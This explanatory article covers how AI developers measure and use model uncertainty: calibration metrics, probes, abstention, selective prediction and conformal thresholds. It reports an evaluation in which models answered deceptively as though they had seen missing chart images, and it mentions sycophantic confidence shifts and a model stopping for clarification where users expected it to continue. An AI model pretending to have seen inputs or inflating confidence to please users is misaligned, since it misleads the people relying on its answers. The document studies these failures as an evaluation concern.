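# How frontier AI developers use uncertainty: calibration training, selective prediction and release decisions

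## Uncertainty signals and the points in development where they are used

Frontier language models are the most capable text-generating AI systems of their day. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them, test them and sell access to them, and each step involves decisions made under uncertainty. That uncertainty is either the model's, about whether a particular answer is right, or the developer's, about what the model as a whole can do, including the harm it could help someone cause.

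Answering one of these questions can leave the other unanswered. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking, without web access, has an accuracy of 55% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. That figure describes how well the model handles such questions overall, but it doesn't help a user tell whether a particular reply is correct. Conversely, a model could give a well-calibrated probability for every chemistry answer while its developer still could not tell whether those answers, taken together, would enable a novice to make a working poison.

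An uncertainty signal is any measurable quantity that indicates how likely an answer, or a judgement about a model, is to be wrong. Developers could use these signals throughout a model's lifecycle, though for different decisions at each stage.

### From pretraining to deployment

In pretraining, the developer trains a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The finished network assigns a probability to every token that could follow a given passage. These probabilities could help the developer choose training data. If the network spreads its probability thinly over many endings to a factual sentence, more text on that subject might help. OpenAI's public account of GPT-5's training data describes filtering for quality, personal information and harmful content, but does not mention using uncertainty in this way. During pretraining, the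 developer itself must forecast whether the new model will be capable enough to need safety tests that its predecessor did not.

Post-training turns the network into an assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a reward function scores them, and the training procedure changes the network's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from a check against a known result. A program compares the model's final number with the answer key to a mathematics problem, or runs the model's code against tests, and typically gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. No person has to judge the answer, so the check is easy to repeat on a very large scale.

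The developer still has to decide what to reward besides correct answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that rewarding only correctness can encourage guessing, and they study rewards that also depend on the model's stated confidence. In a related approach, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking coding tasks with an obstacle nobody could remove, broke its browsing tool, or deleted important content from the user's request, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish.

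Both questions arise in evaluation. A developer can score the model's own confidence, for instance by expected calibration error or the Brier score, two measures of how far confidence strays from outcomes. It also has to decide how far to trust its tests. OpenAI used a language model to grade the factual claims in GPT-5's replies and then had people judge claims independently; people and grader agreed 75% of the time. That rate is an uncertainty signal about the test itself. (On inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did.)

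OpenAI also used statistical significance elsewhere in the same evaluation, where gpt-5-main scored below its predecessor, GPT-4o, on several categories of disallowed content. OpenAI attributed some of the drops to noise, but found the drop on threatening hate speech statistically significant and named that category as a priority for repair.

Developers base release decisions on these tests and the gaps in them. A developer's safety policy may set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards, but the tests may not show whether a model has reached it. For gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI's threshold was the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The company wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

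OpenAI published that statement in a system card, the report a developer releases with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. System cards are the main public record of how developers judged their own models. The developer chooses what goes into the card, so it is good evidence of what the company disclosed, but if it omits something, readers can't tell from the card whether the company did it.

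After release, a system can respond to each request by answering immediately, using more computation, searching the web, asking the user a question, declining, or passing the case to a person. At its launch, GPT-5 included a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed and what the user had asked for. OpenAI kept training the router on data that included measured correctness.

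OpenAI sells a signal of this sort to outside programmers. Its Decisions API (an API is an interface through which other software calls a model) went into beta on October 6, 2026 and became generally available on October 22, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). The service returns a probability, a choice from a fixed list or a score instead of free text. In an example from the Italian article *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026), a customer complains of a double charge, and the model assigns the message to the billing department with probability 0.95 and a confidence of 0.93. The software forwards the message automatically above a threshold that the programmer sets, and a person checks it below that threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of cases that the system handles alone.

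### Five signals about one answer

One example of a short-answer question is "In what year did the first railway bridge over the Firth of Tay, in Scotland, open?" The answer is 1878. The readings below are illustrative.

Token probabilities cost nothing extra, because the network computes them in order to write at all. Suppose the model writes the year as two tokens, "18" with probability 0.9 and then "78" with probability 0.6. The probability of the whole answer is the product:

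p("1878" | question) = p("18" | question) × p("78" | question, "18") = 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

Token probabilities are harder to interpret when a model answers in a full sentence. "The bridge opened in 1878" and "Trains first crossed in 1878" give the same answer but split the probability between them, and each additional word lowers a sentence's probability. To correct for length, researchers often average the log probabilities of the tokens. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) finds that this average is still biased by length, and that token probabilities in general mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about fact. One remedy is to give more weight to the tokens that state the fact, here the digits of the year. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a method that weights tokens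 by keyword importance and entity type. Token probabilities can also mislead in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Once the working has settled on 1878, the probability of copying that year into the answer is close to 1, even if the working was unreliable.

Outside users of the leading closed models have lost much of their access to token probabilities. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not return them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes the same restriction for any GPT-6 request that uses reasoning. Astra always uses reasoning, but users can turn it off in some smaller GPT-6 models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the request for token probabilities as "ignored", but it covers only the layer that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Anthropic's Claude.

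In July 2025, Dong announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (2025) that Gemini models on Google's cloud platform could return logprobs, the log probabilities a model assigns to tokens. J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum why the newer models returned none (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), and the reply was that the 3.X models no longer provide them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model locally can still read its logprobs, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) points out.

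A user can also ask the model how sure it is. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, had models reply in a fixed format with an explanation, an exact answer, and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. For the Tay bridge, the reply might end with "1878" and "85%". This stated confidence takes a few extra tokens and is available from any model that follows instructions.

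Its weakness is that the model generates "85%" like any other text, and nothing forces the figure to agree with the 0.54 above. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Those models are far smaller than frontier systems, so the result may not carry over. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) sums up the research as showing that the method tends to work well for powerful models but leans towards overconfidence.

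Repetition offers another route. Put the Tay question to the model ten times, each time in a fresh conversation, and suppose that seven replies give 1878, two give 1877 and one gives 1887. The agreement rate is 70%. Kuhn and colleagues proposed a finer measure in 2023, semantic entropy, which also deals with the problem of wording. A second model sorts the replies into groups, placing two replies together only if each implies the other, and the entropy comes from the shares p of the groups:

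H = −Σ p ln p = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

Ten matching replies would give 0 and ten different ones about 2.30.

This method requires generating ten answers instead of one, then sorting them. For an agent, which works through a task in many steps, the computation grows with the number of samples times the number of steps, and *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as rarely acceptable when a user is waiting. Outside users can sample repeatedly from any model, though the process is sometimes clumsy. Anthropic's compatibility layer, for example, returns one reply per request, so ten samples take ten requests. Repeated sampling also misses firmly learned mistakes. If the training text mostly gave the wrong year, the model may give that year all ten times.

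A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations instead of its text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the network processes the question and writes its answer. The probe takes one such list, h, and often has the form σ(w·h + b), where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many questions with known answers, stores the activations, and fits w and b so that the output separates right answers from wrong ones. In the Tay bridge example, the output might be 0.7. Most of the effort goes into obtaining the labelled questions, since running the probe afterwards takes almost no compute.

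Probes of a model's activations can pick up information that its stated confidence leaves out. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 for linear probes on the items where the small models' stated confidence was close to useless. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper also cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that the activations carry one signal related to calibration and another related to the stated number, and that the two are orthogonal. A model could therefore contain usable information about its own errors and still state 95% confidence in wrong answers.

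Building a probe requires access to the model's weights, which for a closed model only the developer has. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes a substitute that outsiders can use, a separate model that estimates whether an answer is correct. Trained on responses from seven language models, this estimator reached an AUROC of 0.862 on new responses from the same seven, and it carried over to thirteen others without retraining. The figure is not comparable with the one for probes, because the questions and the models differ. Because the estimator has no access to the answering model's internal state, it presumably learns which kinds of question and answer tend to be associated with errors.

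Finally, the model may write "I don't know". Abstention is a behaviour, it costs nothing to observe, and every user can see it. It is also coarse. It reduces a whole scale of confidence to a yes or a no, at a cut-off that depends on post-training and that the user cannot read off. (A refusal on safety grounds is a separate matter, since it carries no information about whether the answer would have been right.)

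The cut-off becomes visible over many questions. OpenAI reported similar accuracy on SimpleQA for gpt-5-thinking-mini (22%) and the older o4-mini (24%), but hallucination rates of 26% and 75%, respectively. If both rates are shares of all questions, as their sums suggest, the newer model gave no definite answer to about 52% of the questions and the older one to about 1%.

A developer can obtain all five signals from its own model, but an outside user of a closed reasoning model usually gets only three: stated confidence, agreement among samples, and abstention. Independent researchers can therefore check the confidence a closed model states, but not whether its developer has a better internal signal. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* attributes much of the field's focus on external methods to the prevalence of private models.

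### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge. If a model's training text rarely mentioned the first Tay bridge, the model might spread its answers over 1876, 1878 and 1881 when asked what year the bridge opened. More text, or a web search, would narrow the spread.

The shorter question "When did the Tay Bridge open?" has three possible answers. The first railway bridge opened in 1878 and collapsed the next year, its replacement opened in 1887, and a road bridge opened in 1966. A model that knew all three dates could still divide its answers among them, because the question does not specify which bridge. Uncertainty that more knowledge cannot remove is called aleatoric.

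The two kinds of uncertainty can produce the same numbers. Ten samples that split four, four and two have the same entropy whatever caused the split, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* notes that token probabilities alone cannot separate the two kinds either. One practical check is to make the question more specific and sample again. If specifying "the first railway bridge" changes every answer to 1878, the ambiguity caused the split.

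The distinction matters because a model that lacks a fact should look it up or abstain, while a model given an ambiguous request should ask for clarification. In an extreme case, an essential part of the request is missing. OpenAI tested this by removing the images from a set of questions about charts and counting how often its models responded deceptively, for example by answering as though they had seen the chart. The earlier model o3 responded deceptively 87% of the time, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking.

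OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask the user a question when the answer could materially change the result. It warns that the model can therefore stop where the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. The company's guide gives programmers ready-made instructions for making the model ask less.

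## Calibration: definition, measurement and the effect of post-training

A single answer cannot show whether 80% was the right confidence to give it, because the answer is simply right or wrong. Calibration is therefore a property of many answers taken together: of the answers to which a model gives 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Write c for the confidence in an answer and y for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if

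P(y = 1 | c) = c for every confidence c that the model gives.

A model's confidence can be a token probability, the rate of agreement among sampled answers, or a number in the model's written answer, and the same model may be well calibrated by one of these measures and badly calibrated by another. Calibration also depends on the set of questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) includes the question set in its formal definition of calibration, so a model that is calibrated on trivia may not be calibrated on mathematics.

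### Two measures, and the property that calibration leaves out

A test rarely contains enough answers at each exact confidence to check the definition directly, so evaluators sort answers into groups of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over those groups:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₘ the number in group m, accₘ the share of that group that is right, and confₘ its average confidence. The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

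Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of those are right (80%). It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 24 of those are right (60%).

ECE = 0.6 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.06

Brier = (48 × 0.1² + 12 × 0.9² + 24 × 0.4² + 16 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.198

Nearly half of the Brier total comes from the 12 wrong answers at 0.9, since squaring makes confident mistakes expensive.

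A second model could also get 72 of the 100 answers right but assign a confidence of 0.72 to every answer. Its calibration error would be 0 and its Brier score would be 0.202, but its confidence scores would not help someone with time to check only 40 answers choose which ones to check.

The second model lacks discrimination, the tendency for right answers to receive higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC, described earlier for probes, measures discrimination and counts a tie in confidence between a right and a wrong answer as half.

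| Confidence given to the 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 answers, 0.6 for 40 | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.62 |
| 0.72 for every answer | 0 | 0.202 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 for the same 60 answers, 0.6 for 40 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.62 |

The last row shows the first model after a correction that replaces every 0.9 with 0.8. The correction makes its calibration perfect and leaves its discrimination unchanged. No such correction could help the model that always gives 0.72, because it gives every answer the same number. Poor discrimination is usually harder for a developer to fix than poor calibration.

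The Brier score reflects both properties. If the first model always gave its overall accuracy, 72%, as its confidence, it would score 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. Its miscalibration adds 0.006, and its separation of a more accurate group from a less accurate one subtracts 0.0096, so its actual score is 0.198.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is p and the model states confidence c, the expected score is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is lowest at c = p. Tan and colleagues apply the same condition to rewards, and researchers also use the Brier score as a training reward. Expected calibration error (ECE) does not meet this condition, since a model can reach an ECE of 0 by stating its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, even when some questions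 are more likely to be answered correctly than others.

A model can have a low calibration error and still make many mistakes. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out, a model that answered every question wrongly and gave each answer 0% confidence would have a calibration error of 0.

### How groups, questions and graders change the figure

If 30 of the 40 answers at 0.6 in the worked example were right, the model would be overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6, and its ECE would be 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. But if all 100 answers were put in a single group, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.78, and the ECE would be 0. Broad groups can therefore hide errors that run in opposite directions. When groups are very narrow, each contains so few answers that chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy, even if the model is well calibrated.

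Researchers make these choices differently. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used ten groups with equal numbers of answers and counted only the model's preferred option on multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used ten groups of equal width and counted the confidence in all four options. Other evaluators report a root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared gap. The original worked example scores 0.077 by that measure instead of 0.06.

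The choice of questions can matter far more. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Its organisers tried each proposed question on several frontier models and rejected it if the models could answer it (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). About 13,000 questions passed this filter and went on to human reviewers.

That procedure raises calibration error even for a well-calibrated model. Suppose a model has 80% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. On an exam containing only the 200 it got wrong, its accuracy is 0 and its calibration error is 0.80, although the model hasn't changed. The real filter let through some questions the models could answer, because models answer inconsistently from one attempt to the next. It should also affect later models less, since they weren't used in the filtering, though they may share some of their predecessors'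 mistakes.

HLE uses OpenAI's o3-mini to judge whether a reply matches the answer key, but the key is often wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and labelled the other 689 uncertain. On the text-only questions whose question or answer had been corrected, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28 percentage points, so much of its apparent overconfidence on those questions came from errors in the benchmark.

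Zhai and colleagues used frontier models' attempts at the questions to help find and repair the faulty ones, so their corrections may be biased towards answers that models tend to give. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) also reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed HLE physics questions had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. At that rate, a model that answered every question correctly with 100% confidence would still have a measured calibration error of about 16 percentage points.

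### Early evidence: 2022 and 2023

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested whether language models could evaluate their own answers, using models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly without post-training. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with size. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell. The models were much better at comparing the listed options than at identifying when all of them were wrong.

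For open-ended questions, the team had the model write an answer, then showed it the question and answer together and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They used the probability the model assigned to "(A)" as its confidence and called this P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. Including twenty worked examples improved the calibration. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question improved its judgement further, mainly on short-answer tasks.

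In a further experiment, the model had to predict whether it would know the answer before proposing one. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question in a trivia set and trained an extra output on the model to predict the share that were right. On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. On arithmetic, which this training had not covered, its AUROC was higher (0.928) but its Brier score was worse (0.194). It could rank problems by how likely it was to solve them, but the probabilities it gave were wrong. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training lowered the arithmetic Brier score to 0.042. On a story-completion test, the version trained only on trivia gave low probabilities throughout. Its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving 50% every time.

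Kadavath and colleagues also briefly checked models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained on people's comparisons of replies, supplies the reward. These models looked badly miscalibrated. Dividing the log probabilities by the same "temperature" of 2.5, then rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to 1, largely corrected this on three different tests. On a question with two options, this turns a probability of 95% into about 76%. It doesn't change which option the model ranks highest, so the answers stay the same. At least in those models, RLHF had mostly inflated the confidence, which still carried information about which answers were likely to be correct.

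OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the same effect. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, OpenAI compared the probability GPT-4 gave each option with how often that option was right. The expected calibration error rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI tried, so post-training had changed the model's confidence much more than its ability to pick the right option.

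An error of 0.074 is still modest. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 answered 93% of medical licensing questions correctly when it gave its chosen options an average probability of 0.96. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

### Why post-training makes models overconfident

Pretraining scores a model with a proper scoring rule, the log of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose that, across many questions, a model gives its top answer a 70% probability, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability to other answers would lower its training loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They conjecture, with partial proofs, that pretraining makes such adjustments whenever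 they are easy to learn.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three possible answers and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer. If it samples from those probabilities, its average reward is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. If it always gives the first answer, its average reward is 0.70. The reward doesn't penalise overconfidence, so training pushes the probability of the first answer towards 1, even though that answer is still right only 70% of the time.

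The measurements by Nakkiran and colleagues broadly fit this account. In more than 650 experiments on open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, they drew 50 replies to each question, grouped the replies by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. Models with only pretraining were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and these were typically overconfident. A comparison of three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model comes close to isolating the cause. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and stayed fairly well calibrated after training on example conversations, which uses the same loss as pretraining. It became significantly miscalibrated after direct preference optimization, which trains the model to favour replies people preferred over those they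 rejected.

Human preferences may also introduce bias. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that the reward models used in RLHF often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) identifies sycophancy as another source of bias, where a model shifts its confidence to agree with the user's beliefs.

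The chat format makes calibration somewhat worse still. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open-weight models on MMLU before post-training, after it, and after it with the usual markers for user and assistant turns. Average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19 with post-training and to 0.22 with the chat markers, while accuracy rose by about 5 points in all. They then showed the post-trained models the same answers either as the model's own reply or as the user's suggestion. Confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average for the "own" answers, depending on how the researchers asked for it. This suggests presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it before asking how likely it is to be right. Doing so narrowed the calibration gap with the pretrained models without any retraining.

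Models that reason in writing before answering can be underconfident as well as overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining calibrates a model only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers in advance, and that on a hard problem it cannot do this until it has done the working. When they let pretrained models reason through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often led by only a small margin, so the models were underconfident. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on harder, competition-style ones.

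### Reasoning models and Humanity's Last Exam

For each HLE question, a model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The benchmark reports root-mean-square calibration error in percentage points. Phan and colleagues tested eight models for the exam's release in January 2025. Accuracy ranged from 2.7% to 13.4%, and calibration error from 73 to 89. The reasoning models did only a little better than the others: OpenAI's o1 had an error of 83, compared with 89 for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest, at 73.

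A year later, Zhai and colleagues tested newer models on the text-only questions in the original and corrected versions of the exam and found smaller but still large errors.

| Model | Accuracy, original (%) | Calibration error, original | Accuracy, corrected (%) | Calibration error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 40 | 47 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33 | 45 | 43 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 | 55 | 39 | 46 |
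| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 56 | 36 | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 56 | 48 | 49 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30 | 66 | 38 | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 73 | 29 | 63 |

A model that always states 100% confidence would have a calibration error of roughly 100 minus its accuracy. On the corrected exam, that would be 52 points for Gemini 3 Pro. Its actual error was 49, so its stated confidence gave very little warning that it might be wrong. For Claude Opus 4.6, the corresponding figure would be 53, and its actual error was 32. The two models were about equally accurate, so the difference must lie in how they reported their confidence. Even 32 points is a large error, although the selection of questions accounts for some unknown part of it.

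These scores don't show how much of the overconfidence came from post-training, because the exam has no results for the same models before post-training. Open-weight models allow that comparison. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics with rewards for correct answers only, and asked it to state its confidence before and after training. On mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 56% to 67% and ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.32. ECE fell mostly because the model was right more often, and its stated confidence became little better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A model that is always nearly certain has an ECE close to its error rate, which was 0.33 after training.

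Outside mathematics, on factual questions and other kinds of reasoning, the same training lowered accuracy from 51% to 47%, raised ECE from 0.34 to 0.48, and lowered AUROC from 0.65 to 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, the model's average stated confidence rose from about 85% to about 95%.

Studies disagree about how post-training affects calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared Qwen3 models before and after post-training and found lower ECE and higher AUROC afterwards, across model sizes and with three ways of measuring confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, however, found that the ECE of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 0.04 to 0.14 after post-training. Higher accuracy could by itself lower the ECE of an overconfident model, as it did in Lee and Lee's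 mathematics tests, but it would not necessarily raise AUROC. Some of the conflict may come from scoring, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues counted the model's confidence in wrong options as well as in its chosen answer.

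## Selective prediction: when a system answers, declines or hands over

A selective predictor is a model that answers questions plus a rule for deciding which of its answers to give. In the notation of *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026), f(x) is the answer to question x, and g(x) is 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it withholds it. The rule usually compares a confidence score κ(x) with a threshold τ:

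g(x) = 1 if κ(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. (Research papers often report selective risk instead, which is 1 minus selective accuracy if every wrong answer counts equally.)

The model in the earlier example answers 60 of 100 questions at a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right. It answers the other 40 at 0.6 and gets 24 right. With a threshold of 0.5, it answers everything and is right 72% of the time. With a threshold of 0.8, it answers only the first group, so coverage falls to 60% and selective accuracy rises to 80%. This withholds 16 wrong answers and 24 right ones. If the model also answered a random half of the second group, coverage would be 80% and accuracy about 75%.

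Varying the threshold across its full range gives a curve of accuracy against coverage. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the usual single-number summary, the area under the corresponding curve of risk against coverage. That area averages over every level of coverage, including levels nobody would choose, so an operator who needs to answer 90% of questions should look at the curve near 90%.

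*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) reports how accuracy changed for 20 models when only their most confident answers were counted, and the results varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 92.7% of the time on all questions and 98.7% of the time on the 30% where it was most confident. Per 100 questions, answering only that 30% cuts the wrong answers from about seven to fewer than one, but it also withholds about 63 right answers. GPT-5.4 rose from 92.4% to 96.8% at the same coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed about the same at every coverage level because it was confident about nearly everything. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 85.3% overall to 55.1% at 30% coverage and 11.3% at 10%, so selecting its answers by confidence would have raised the error rate.

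When the threshold for writing "I don't know" is built into the model, users cannot change it, so they get a single point instead of a curve of error rate against the share of questions answered. The SimpleQA rates that OpenAI published with GPT-5 give such points if they are read as shares of all questions.

| Model, without web access | Coverage (%) | Selective accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 95 | 58 |
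| o3 | 100 | 54 |
| gpt-5-main | 93 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 46 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 48 | 46 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 42 | 26 |
| o4-mini | 99 | 24 |

Answers from gpt-5-thinking-mini were nearly twice as likely to be right as answers from o4-mini. But gpt-5-thinking-nano abstained more often than gpt-5-thinking-mini, and about three in four of its answers were wrong, so a high abstention rate does not show that a model's answers are reliable.

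### Ranking chooses the answers, calibration sets the threshold

A system needs only the ranking of its answers to pick the best 60 out of 100. The earlier correction from 0.9 to 0.8 doesn't change that ranking, so the curve stays the same. A better ranking would change the curve a lot. A perfect ranking would put the 72 right answers ahead of the 28 wrong ones, so the system could answer 72 questions without a mistake.

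*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes a way to check how much accuracy is lost to poor ranking. The developer trains a second predictor to forecast the model's errors and measures its advantage, A, over the forecast implied by the model's own confidence. If no such predictor has an advantage greater than A, the loss from misranking is at most √(2A) at every level of coverage. This bound is loose, since an advantage of only 0.005 still allows a loss of up to 0.1, or ten points of accuracy. The test is probably more useful when the second predictor has a clear advantage, because it then identifies the questions that the model misranks.

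Calibration matters when someone has to choose the threshold before seeing results. Suppose a developer wants a model to give only answers that are at least 85% likely to be right, and sets τ = 0.85. The original model answers 60 questions with a stated confidence of 0.9 but gets only 80% of them right, so it misses the target. The corrected model correctly answers none, because neither group reaches 85% accuracy.

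Calibration can worsen within a single answer even when ranking does not. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) measured confidence at three successive positions in a chain of reasoning. AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.73, 0.74 and 0.76, but calibration was worst at the last position.

Two signals can also rank answers about equally well but differ in how closely they let an operator hit a chosen error rate. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measured the two properties separately on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model. On biomedical questions, a probe of the model's activations had almost the same ranking score as a different probe combined with the answer's probability (0.214 and 0.217, where lower is better). The single probe missed the target error rate by an average of 29 points, and the combination missed it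 by 17. Some of these misses may come from targets at which the system answered nothing, because the paper's scoring can then count the model's whole error rate as the miss.

### Conformal methods

A developer can avoid relying on the model's numbers by setting the threshold from graded examples. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) states the aim as meeting a limit on risk while answering as many questions as possible. Conformal methods do this with a guarantee that holds for a finite sample and any confidence signal, however badly calibrated. One basic version works like this:

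1. Collect n questions that played no part in training, from the same source as the questions users will ask, and grade the model's answers to them.
2. Choose a limit α on the share of all questions that may receive a wrong answer.
3. For each possible threshold τ, count W(τ), the number of wrong answers with a confidence of at least τ.
4. Use the lowest threshold for which (W(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

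The probability that the next question gets a wrong answer is then at most α, provided it comes from the same source as the other n questions. Such a question is no more likely than any of the others to be one of the failures. Adding 1 to the count covers the worst case, in which the new question is a failure.

With 999 graded questions in the proportions of the running example, about 600 answers have a confidence of 0.9, and 120 of those are wrong. If the system answers only these questions, the result is (120 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 12.1%, which is within a limit α of 15%. If it answers every question, the result is about 28%, so the threshold has to stay above 0.6.

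The limit here applies to all questions, including those the system declines. Users probably care more about the answers they receive, and 20% of those are wrong. Limiting the error rate among given answers takes a different calculation, because that rate can rise or fall as the threshold rises. A developer can compute an upper confidence bound on the rate. The one-sided 95% bound is about 23% for 120 errors in 600 answers, and about 30% for 12 errors in 60. A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the best one needs to make a further correction, since one of them may look good by luck.

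The guarantee fails when users' questions differ from the sample. Suppose that after launch people ask harder questions, and the answers at 0.9 are right only 60% of the time. Wrong answers then reach 24% of all questions, against a promised 15%. This can go unnoticed because the confidence scores and coverage may not change. The problem is worse for a general-purpose assistant, since its users keep finding new things to ask. Changing the model, its instructions or its tools also invalidates the sample, and a new one has to be graded, which is hard for open-ended requests. If the answer key is wrong, the guarantee covers agreement with the key rather than correctness.

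Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only on average, so a system could stay within the 15% limit overall while doing very badly on drug doses if it did very well on geography. Group-conditional methods aim to meet the limit within each group of questions, but they need enough graded questions from each group.

### Alternatives to answering

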